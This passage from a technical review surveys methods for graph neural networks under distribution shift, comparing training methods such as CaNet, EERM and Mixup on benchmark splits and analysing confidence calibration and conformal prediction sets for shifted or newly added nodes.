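log Σₑ p(Y | G, e) · p₀(e) = log Σₑ q(e | G) · [p(Y | G, e) · p₀(e) / q(e | G)]

≥ Σₑ q(e | G) · log p(Y | G, e) − Σₑ q(e | G) · log [q(e | G) / p₀(e)]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. CaNet maximises the second line, whose first term rewards correct predictions and whose second term penalises guesses that depend strongly on the ego-graph.

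In practice, each layer of CaNet contains K branches, which are separate sets of weights for combining a node with its neighbours. The layer works in three steps:

1. From the node's current description, calculate K probabilities πₖ, one for each pseudo-environment.
2. Add some random noise and turn the result into K weights eₖ that sum to 1.
3. Run all K branches and add up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

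With equal probabilities for all pseudo-environments, the training loss over n nodes and L layers is

(1/n) · Σᵥ [ −log(predicted probability of v's true class) + (λ/L) · Σₗ Σₖ eₖ · (log πₖ + log K) ]

where l runs over the layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With three branches, a node that uses each of them equally has no penalty. If its probabilities and weights are both 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 before multiplying by λ. A very strong penalty would make every node use the same even mix of branches.

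Wu, Nie and colleagues do not require the pseudo-environments to match real contexts such as years. We can therefore also describe CaNet as a GNN that selects among several sets of weights, with a penalty for relying on only a few of them.

### A gain of 13 points that nobody has reproduced

These are the results of Wu, Nie and colleagues for GAT after training on arXiv papers from 2005 to 2014:

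| Training | 2005–2014 | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7% | 57.2% | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Mixup | 59.8% | 57.2% | 55.3% | 47.2% |
| CaNet | 62.9% | 60.4% | 58.5% | 59.6% |

Mixup was the best alternative to CaNet on the latest papers. Every alternative that fit in memory lost between 8 and 9 points over the last step, while CaNet gained one point.

Some of CaNet's advantage may come from its architecture, which, unlike a plain GCN or GAT, gives a node's own description separate weights. However, these extra weights cannot explain the whole gain, because accuracy clearly dropped when Wu, Nie and colleagues replaced the estimator with a plain average over the branches.

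In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested CaNet on splits from *GOOD*, where it beat ordinary training in 8 of 16 comparisons. On Cora, the differences ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.6. CaNet ran out of memory on arXiv, so they could not check the 13-point gain. Wu, Nie and colleagues had run it on arXiv with a 16 GB graphics card, so different settings may have caused the failure.

### Why was CaNet more accurate on shifted Cora?

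On Cora, the GAT version of CaNet was 97.3% accurate on the OOD test and 95.9% on the ID test. A shift normally makes a task harder, so the higher OOD accuracy may be due to how the experimenters built the test.

Wu, Nie and colleagues made six versions of the Cora graph with the same papers, links and labels. For each version, they used a GCN with random weights to generate extra features from each paper's true label and the version number, then added these to the original features. They used versions 1 to 3 for training and the ID test, and versions 4 to 6 for the OOD test.

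The extra features therefore encode information about the test papers' labels, but differently in each version. A model that ignored them would have only the words and citations, from which a GCN reached 81.5% on Cora in 2018, although it was trained on only 20 labelled papers per class. Scores above 95% suggest that the models still use the extra features on the OOD test.

The OOD versions also contain every paper, including those used for training. At least half of the OOD test papers therefore appear in the training data with the same words, citations and label. If a model got all of these papers right and 95.9% of the others, it would score 98.0%. This overlap alone could explain why the OOD score is higher.

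The test does show whether a model can handle features whose code has changed. A GCN with ordinary training scored only 74.3%, but just switching to GAT raised this to 91.1%, and using Mixup with the GCN raised it to 92.8%. CaNet's GCN version reached 96.1%.

The similar Cora test for EERM uses artificial labels that another GNN with random weights computes from the original features. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test, ordinary training reached 91.6% accuracy with a GCN and 99.7% with GraphSAGE, so a model can do well on it without a special training method.

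### General-purpose remedies

Several methods developed for images and other independent examples also work with GNNs.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn node descriptions for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. In practice, it adds a penalty if rescaling the model's outputs would reduce the error in any single environment.

The Pair-Align tests included domain-adversarial training (DANN), which trains the GNN against a second classifier that predicts each node's environment. DANN can remove useful information if class proportions differ between environments.

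GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever environment currently has the highest error. This protects small groups that have little effect on the average error, but only if the training data include them.

Mixup trains a model on blends of two nodes. If the nodes are papers, the model learns to give a blend of 70% of one paper and 30% of another their two labels in the same proportions. The graph version blends the model's internal representations of nodes and their neighbours, and it doesn't require environment labels.

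Gui and colleagues compared these methods on the 14 node-level splits of *GOOD*, using a GCN and supplying environment labels to the methods that need them. The table gives OOD scores for six of the splits.

| Method | Cora, degree, covariate | arXiv, degree, covariate | arXiv, time, concept | Twitch, concept | WebKB, covariate | CBAS, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.3 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 57.3 | 14.3 | 82.4 |
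| IRM | 56.3 | 59.0 | 67.4 | 59.2 | 13.5 | 83.2 |
| DANN | 56.1 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 15.1 | 82.5 |
| GroupDRO | 56.3 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 17.2 | 82.0 |
| Mixup | 58.2 | 57.6 | 64.8 | 55.3 | 17.5 | 64.6 |
| EERM | 56.9 | out of memory | out of memory | 51.9 | 24.6 | 64.3 |

IRM, DANN, GroupDRO, VREx and Deep CORAL all came within 0.7 points of ordinary training on all eight splits of Cora and arXiv. VREx penalises differences in error between recorded environments, as EERM does with edited ones. Deep CORAL makes features vary together in the same way in every environment.

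Mixup had the highest score on 6 of the 14 splits, more than any other method. But it scored below ordinary training on 7 splits, including one by 18 points, the concept split of CBAS.

EERM's best result was a 10-point lead over ordinary training on the covariate split of WebKB. When Wang and colleagues repeated this comparison with a GCN, EERM scored 16.2% and ordinary training 16.1%.

### Ensembles and simpler changes to the model

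On their popularity, locality and density splits, Bazhenov and colleagues also tested an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several GNNs trained from different random starts. They ranked six methods on each of seven graphs. These are the average ranks on the OOD nodes, where 1 is best:

| Method | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Ensemble | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
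| EERM | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| DANN | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Deep CORAL | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Neither of the two leading methods tries to identify stable relations. Mixup also had the best average rank on the ID nodes of all three splits, so it seems to improve the GNN in general rather than correct a particular shift.

Bazhenov and colleagues then changed the GNN and kept ordinary training. They replaced the first of three graph layers with a plain neural network, added connections that let descriptions skip a layer, and used GraphSAGE's way of combining neighbours. All three changes let the model treat a node's own features more separately from its neighbours'. In 13 of 21 combinations of graph and shift, the new version did better on the OOD nodes. It did worse in 2 and was not significantly different in 6.

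Guo and colleagues changed one part of a GCN at a time and tested the results on 11 splits from *GOOD*, tuning the models on ID nodes only. GAT beat the GCN on 10 splits, and its average gain over all 11 was about one point. A GNN that first processes each node's features and only then averages over neighbours beat the GCN on 9. Its largest gain was on the concept split of arXiv by degree, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 65.4%. That gain is far larger than any training method achieved on the same split in the tests by Gui and colleagues.

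DGAT, a model that combines both ideas, had the best OOD score on 9 of the 11 splits. With ordinary training, DGAT had an F1 of 73.1 on Elliptic, compared with 50.9 for a GCN. Training the GCN with EERM raised its F1 only to 54.0.

No architecture is best everywhere. Guo and colleagues left out the CBAS dataset because it is small. When Wang and colleagues included it, a GCN scored 78.6% on the covariate split, compared with 65.2% for GAT. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) adds that earlier comparisons covered only variants of message passing or only node-level tasks. It calls for systematic tests of graph transformers that let a node draw on any other node in the graph.

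### The strongest results for a new training method

Wang and colleagues offer a reason why IRM and VREx help so little on graphs. They prove that both methods can find the stable weights in a version of the venue and citation example without links. With links, a GNN must also average over the right number of steps. Suppose the label depends on venue scores one step away, but the GNN averages over two steps. The best weight for venue then depends on the pattern of links, which differs between environments. A model that correctly ignores the citation index may therefore fail the methods' test of stability, while some models that use it pass.

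Wang and colleagues' own method, CIA, trains the GNN to produce similar representations for nodes of the same class in different environments. A second version, CIA-LRA, needs no environment labels and compares same-class nodes within a few steps of each other. It gives the most weight to pairs that have a similar share of neighbours from their own class but different mixes of neighbours from other classes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that only the nodes' spurious features differ.

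The strongest evidence that a training method can help comes from CIA-LRA, which beat ordinary training in all 24 comparisons on *GOOD*. With GAT, it raised average OOD accuracy from 57.7% to 61.9% on the covariate splits and from 59.6% to 63.0% on the concept splits. Part of this average improvement comes from large gains on the small CBAS and WebKB tests. The gains were between 2.7 and 5.7 points on Cora and below one point on all four arXiv splits. As with CaNet's 13 points, the method's inventors reported these results themselves.

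Developers of newer methods often compare them with older ones. *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025) divides the field into methods that seek invariant features and methods that augment the data, and puts EERM in the second group. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) uses EERM, SR-GNN, IRM and GroupDRO as baselines, along with three ordinary GNNs for changing graphs. The comparison with ordinary GNNs is more important, because a new method can beat EERM and still be worse than ordinary training.

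### What a single graph cannot reveal

Wu and colleagues prove that combining the mean and variance leads to a good solution if the variance is taken over real environments. Their algorithm uses edited graphs instead, and they do not prove that these graphs resemble any environment where the model will be used.

In an experiment that bears on this difference, Wang and colleagues replaced EERM's variance term with CIA. They also tried CIA with the environments recorded in *GOOD*. The table gives GAT's OOD accuracy, averaged over the covariate and concept splits.

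| Training | Cora, degree | Cora, words | CBAS | WebKB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.3% | 64.1% | 69.9% | 28.6% |
| EERM | 47.3% | 57.8% | 60.7% | 29.4% |
| CIA with EERM's edited graphs | 57.3% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 29.5% |
| CIA with recorded environments | 59.5% | 65.2% | 71.9% | 33.4% |

CIA was more accurate with recorded environments than with edited graphs on all four datasets, and with edited graphs it was less accurate than ordinary training on three of them. But the recorded environments have an unusual advantage, because Gui and colleagues designed the training groups to contain clues about the shift in the test. Real records may be less helpful, since Wu, Nie and colleagues found that known contexts such as publication years may not be informative enough to guide a GNN.

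A single training graph cannot show which relations will last. For example, suppose every machine-learning paper in the training graph contains the word "neural" and has many citations, while no operating-systems paper has either property. Suppose also that every later paper has exactly one of the two properties. The later machine-learning papers could then be the ones that contain the word or the ones that have many citations.

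Any model trained on this graph gives the same answers in both futures, so each answer is right in one and wrong in the other. Its average accuracy over the two futures is exactly 50%. A different training objective would not change this. Adapting to the new graph without labels would not help either, because the later papers and their links can look identical in both futures. One correctly labelled later paper would be enough to determine which future occurred.

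## Does the model's confidence reveal the shift?

A GNN's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class, tends to fall on nodes that are poorly connected or far from its training nodes. Confidence can stay high under other shifts, and a fall in confidence doesn't show how much accuracy has dropped.

Researchers use a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy, to detect shifted nodes, and to produce sets of possible labels. The first use requires calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy, so that 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. Detection means telling shifted nodes from ordinary ones. Label sets are judged by coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label. Confidence can work for one of these uses and fail for another. Suppose average confidence falls from 95% to 85% on new nodes while accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. The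 drop in confidence helps to detect the new nodes, but it is much smaller than the drop in accuracy, so the model is badly calibrated on them.

### Detecting shifted nodes

The entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is a simple warning sign. It rises as the model spreads its probability over more classes. With two classes, probabilities of 90% and 10% give an entropy of 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Bazhenov and colleagues tested how well entropy separates the ID and OOD nodes of their structural splits. They measured this with ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a random OOD node has higher entropy than a random ID node.

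| Graph | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computer | 88.5% | 86.5% | 44.2% |
| Amazon Photo | 92.1% | 93.3% | 41.1% |
| Coauthor CS | 83.3% | 85.7% | 50.9% |
| Coauthor Physics | 86.6% | 87.7% | 37.5% |
| CoraML | 75.7% | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| CiteSeer | 68.0% | 89.9% | 66.9% |
| PubMed | 68.6% | 66.3% | 58.6% |
| Amazon products | 88.5% | 88.6% | 36.0% |
| Average | 81.4% | 85.7% | 52.1% |

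Entropy detects the popularity and locality shifts fairly well, but its average score on the density shift is close to random guessing. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute this to a known limit of standard GNNs, which cannot count triangles. The density split sorts nodes by their clustering coefficient, which depends on how many triangles a node belongs to. For example, six nodes with identical features can be linked as two separate triangles or as one ring of six. Every node has two neighbours either way, so every layer computes the same averages. The GNN therefore gives the same output for both graphs, even though the clustering coefficient is 1 in the triangles and 0 in the ring.

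This can only be part of the explanation. If density were the only difference between the two groups and the GNN could not detect it, every graph would score about 50%, but the scores range from 36% to 82%. On four graphs the GNN was more confident on the shifted nodes than on the ordinary ones. The OOD half of this split mixes well-connected hubs with nodes that have a single neighbour, and these probably push entropy in opposite directions. The scores also roughly follow the losses in accuracy, so entropy may mostly measure how hard a node is to classify. CoraML lost the most accuracy on the density split and had the highest detection score, while the Amazon products graph lost the least and had the lowest score.

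Under the locality split, however, how well entropy detects the shift is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model loses. Entropy separated the groups about equally well on CiteSeer and Coauthor CS, but the GCN lost 26.5% of its accuracy on CiteSeer and 1.2% on Coauthor CS.

A score of 86% is also modest for judging single nodes. If entropy followed bell curves of equal width in both groups, a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary nodes would catch about 45% of shifted ones. If one node in 20 were shifted, two thirds of the flagged nodes would be false alarms. A shift in a whole batch is much easier to detect, by comparing the average entropy of a few hundred new nodes with that of old ones.

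Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is another signal. If one GNN gives two classes 90% and 10% and another gives them 10% and 90%, the average prediction has high entropy because the models disagree. If both give 50% and 50%, the average is the same but there is no disagreement, which suggests that the node is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. Among six methods, disagreement had the best average rank for detecting the locality shift (1.1), while the entropy of a single GNN's prediction had the best average rank for the popularity shift (1.4).

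Making a GNN more accurate on shifted nodes can make them harder to detect. When Bazhenov and colleagues tested the design changes that had mostly raised accuracy, detection got worse on all seven graphs for popularity and on six of seven for locality. For density, it improved on four graphs and got worse on three. They see a trade-off between classifying shifted nodes well and detecting them. Worse detection isn't necessarily a defect. If a model is equally accurate on shifted and unshifted nodes, its confidence should be about equal too, and good calibration would then produce an entropy score near 50%.

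### How far confidence drifts from accuracy

Bahi calculates the drift for the contextual stochastic block model. A linear GNN averages the neighbours' features and multiplies the result by a fixed scale to get a number t. It then gives class +1 the probability

σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

so t = 2.2 means 90% confidence. For nodes of class +1, t follows a bell curve with mean m and variance s². For class −1, the mean is −m. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a node with a given t belongs to class +1 are

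exp(−(t − m)²/2s²) / exp(−(t + m)²/2s²) = exp(2mt/s²)

The true accuracy at confidence σ(t) is therefore σ(κt), with κ = 2m/s². Calibration on the training graph sets the scale so that κ = 1. If the homophily then changes from h to h′ and the scale stays fixed,

κ = [(2h′ − 1)/(1 + 4h′(1 − h′)ρ)] ÷ [(2h − 1)/(1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ)]

where ρ is r² divided by the variance of the feature noise. A κ below 1 means that the model is overconfident, and a κ above 1 means that it is underconfident.

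In the earlier example, ρ = 1 and homophily falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The two brackets are 0.102 and 0.588, so κ = 0.17. For a prediction made with 90% confidence, κt is 0.38 and the true accuracy is 59%. The next table covers this change and others to the same model, which starts with ten neighbours per node.

| Change | κ | Accuracy at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily rises to 0.95 | 1.29 | 94% |
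| None | 1 | 90% |
| Feature noise doubles | 0.31 | 67% |
| Neighbours fall from ten to two | 0.20 | 61% |
| Homophily falls to 0.6 | 0.17 | 59% |
| Homophily falls to 0.3 | −0.37 | 31% |

Independent noise can only make this model overconfident, because it adds variance without adding signal.

The row for two neighbours differs from Bahi's claim that κ does not depend on degree, which holds only if both graphs have the same degree. The variance s² is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours, so changing the degree from d to d′ multiplies κ by d′/d. Degree also varies within a graph, so a single scale that is right on average leaves this model overconfident on nodes with few neighbours and underconfident on hubs, even before any shift.

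### One temperature corrects a uniform shift

Temperature scaling divides t by a number T before the model converts it to a probability. With T = 1/κ, the confidence σ(t/T) equals the true accuracy σ(κt) for every t. If κ is the same for all nodes, one temperature corrects the confidence on every node, and using a different temperature for some nodes can only make calibration worse. In the example, T = 5.8 turns a confidence of 90% into 59%. The predictions stay the same, so accuracy remains at 67%.

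In Bahi's simulations, the predicted temperature was within 0.11 of the best one on average. But a temperature can't correct every shift. At a homophily of 0.3, κ is negative and the model's predictions need reversing. A common offset in the features, like the one in the citation-index example, adds a constant to every t, and dividing by T doesn't remove it. With an offset of +1 and h = 0.9, that constant is about 11.8, so a node the model gives a 90% probability of class +1 almost certainly belongs to class −1.

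Choosing T also requires knowing how accurate the model is on the new graph. Bahi's method, STAC, estimates this accuracy in two ways, neither of which needs labels. One estimate is the share of predictions above a confidence threshold carried over from training, and the other is how often predictions agree after small changes to the features and links. STAC takes the lower estimate and chooses T so that the model's average confidence matches it.

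On artificial graphs, this roughly halved the calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. On five real graphs with added feature noise, it increased the error every time.

| Graph | No correction | Temperature from training graph | STAC | Temperature from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
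| Amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| Tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| Minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| Questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

Predictions can be stable under small changes and still be wrong. On Amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%.

The last column is more encouraging because a single temperature was enough on every graph. Fitting one number should take few labels. With labels for 400 randomly chosen nodes from the new graph, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

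### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted label with a set that contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*, worked out when this is valid for GNNs. The usual version works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled nodes for calibration and keep their labels out of training.
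2. Give each of them a score for how badly its true label fits the prediction, for example 1 minus the probability of that label.
3. For a target of 90%, sort the scores and take number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new node, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration papers, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that threshold is 0.8, a new paper with probabilities of 55% for machine learning, 30% for language and 15% for operating systems gets the set {machine learning, language}.

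The guarantee requires the calibration nodes and the new node to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The new node's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, although a poor model will produce large prediction sets.

Huang and colleagues prove that a random split between calibration and test nodes is enough for this, even though the nodes are linked and, in the transductive setting, the GNN processes both groups together. Training uses neither group's labels, and nothing in the GNN depends on which of these nodes are for calibration, so each node's score would be the same however the split turned out. The calibration scores are therefore a random draw from a fixed set, and it doesn't matter that neighbours' scores are correlated.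 The method *HeAD-CP* (July 2026) still relies on the same argument for its guarantee.

Huang and colleagues' conformal method, with a target of 95%, produced prediction sets that contained the true label for just over 95% of nodes on each of the eight classification graphs. On PubMed, sets built from temperature-scaled probabilities contained the true label for only 89.9% of nodes.

However, the guarantee is only an average over all nodes. On Cora, ordinary conformal prediction covered 95% of papers overall but only 78% in the worst group when papers were grouped by PageRank. When coverage differs between groups, overall coverage can fall if the mix of nodes changes. For example, if a method covers 97% of one kind of node and 87% of another, its overall coverage falls from 95% to 91% when the second kind grows from a fifth of the graph to three fifths.

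### Why the guarantee fails for later nodes

Later nodes are not a random draw from the same pool, so coverage can fall. In the block model with ten neighbours, suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 99% of nodes when homophily h is 0.9. If h falls to 0.6 and the threshold stays the same, coverage drops to 72% by the bell-curve formula. The average set grows only from 1.01 to 1.09 labels, so the drop is hard to detect from set size.

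Adding nodes to a graph can break exchangeability, even if the new nodes resemble the old ones. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024), in *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, point out that new nodes send messages to the calibration nodes, which changes those nodes' scores. A threshold set last year was therefore computed from ego-graphs that have since changed. To correct for this, the paper recomputes the calibration scores on the current graph before each prediction.

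Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested this on seven graphs by adding nodes in random order, with a target of 90% coverage. Coverage was off by 2.7 to 6.4 percentage points with old scores, mostly because the sets were larger than necessary, and by 0.04 to 1.25 points with recomputed scores. The guarantee requires every order of arrival to be equally likely, or a similar condition on links, and they acknowledge that real graphs may not satisfy either. In a citation graph, for example, some orders are impossible because papers on a topic invented in 2019 could not have arrived in 2012.

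### Relaxing exchangeability

If only the inputs change, weighting the calibration scores can restore average coverage. Each weight is an input's frequency in the test data divided by its frequency in the training data, as *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) explains for data in general. If low-degree nodes make up 10% of the calibration set and 40% of the new nodes, each gets a weight of 4. The true ratio for whole ego-graphs is much harder to estimate, and no such weights correct a change in how labels depend on ego-graphs.

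For graphs that change over time, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, instead limit how far coverage can fall:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ/(1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here α is the allowed miss rate, wᵢ is the weight of calibration node i, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of scores changes if that node and the test node swap places. Suppose 50 recent calibration nodes have d = 0.02 and 50 old ones have d = 0.2. With equal weights and a target of 95%, the bound guarantees 84% coverage. Dropping the old nodes raises the guarantee to 93%. In practice nobody knows these distances, because they depend on the labels of future nodes.

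Their method, NCPNet, learns the weights and smooths each score over neighbours in the graph and in time. With a target of 95%, it covered 95% to 99% of cases on Wikipedia and Reddit data with three GNNs. One standard score covered only 84% to 88% on the Wikipedia data with two of those GNNs. Another standard score, RAPS, covered 99% or more there without accounting for time, but its sets contained on average 1.7 to 1.8 of the two possible labels, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for NCPNet.

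In *Valid Conformal Prediction for Dynamic GNNs*, Davis, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) combine the snapshots of a changing graph into one larger graph that an ordinary GNN can process. This gives valid prediction sets in several situations without exchangeability, but their hardest case still needs the process that generates the data to stay roughly the same over time.

A method from November 2026 drops such assumptions and corrects itself as labels arrive. Xu, Lu and Giannakis (2026), in *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs*, update the threshold q after each prediction:

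q ← q + η · (miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. The changes balance when there are nine hits for every miss, so coverage approaches 90% over time however the graph changes. The method, GLocalCP, also makes a local correction, which carries over mainly to nodes with similar descriptions.

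These are the results on the arXiv graph, where papers arrived by year and the GNN stayed fixed after training on about 10% of them:

| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Average set size, out of 40 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| NAPS-U | 100% | 40.0 |
| DAPS | 86.5% | 6.2 |
| SNAPS | 86.1% | 6.1 |
| GLocalCP | 90.0% | 10.6 |

NAPS-U met the target by listing every subject for every paper, which doesn't help a moderator. Across seven graphs, coverage was between 73% and 88% for DAPS and SNAPS, and between 90.0% and 90.2% for GLocalCP. The comparison favours GLocalCP, because it was built to learn from each new label and the other two were designed mainly for the transductive setting. Only the arXiv papers arrived in date order. The nodes of the other six graphs arrived in random order, so those graphs grew without a real change over time.

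On a graph of computer products, removing the local correction also raised the coverage error in the worst neighbourhood of similar nodes from 1.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

A guarantee about the long-run average is weak by itself, because a method that listed every label nine times out of ten and no labels the tenth time would also include the true label 90% of the time. GLocalCP's guarantee also depends on learning the true label after each prediction. An archive whose moderators check every new paper can provide those labels, but a bank may wait months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and for most payments it may never find out.
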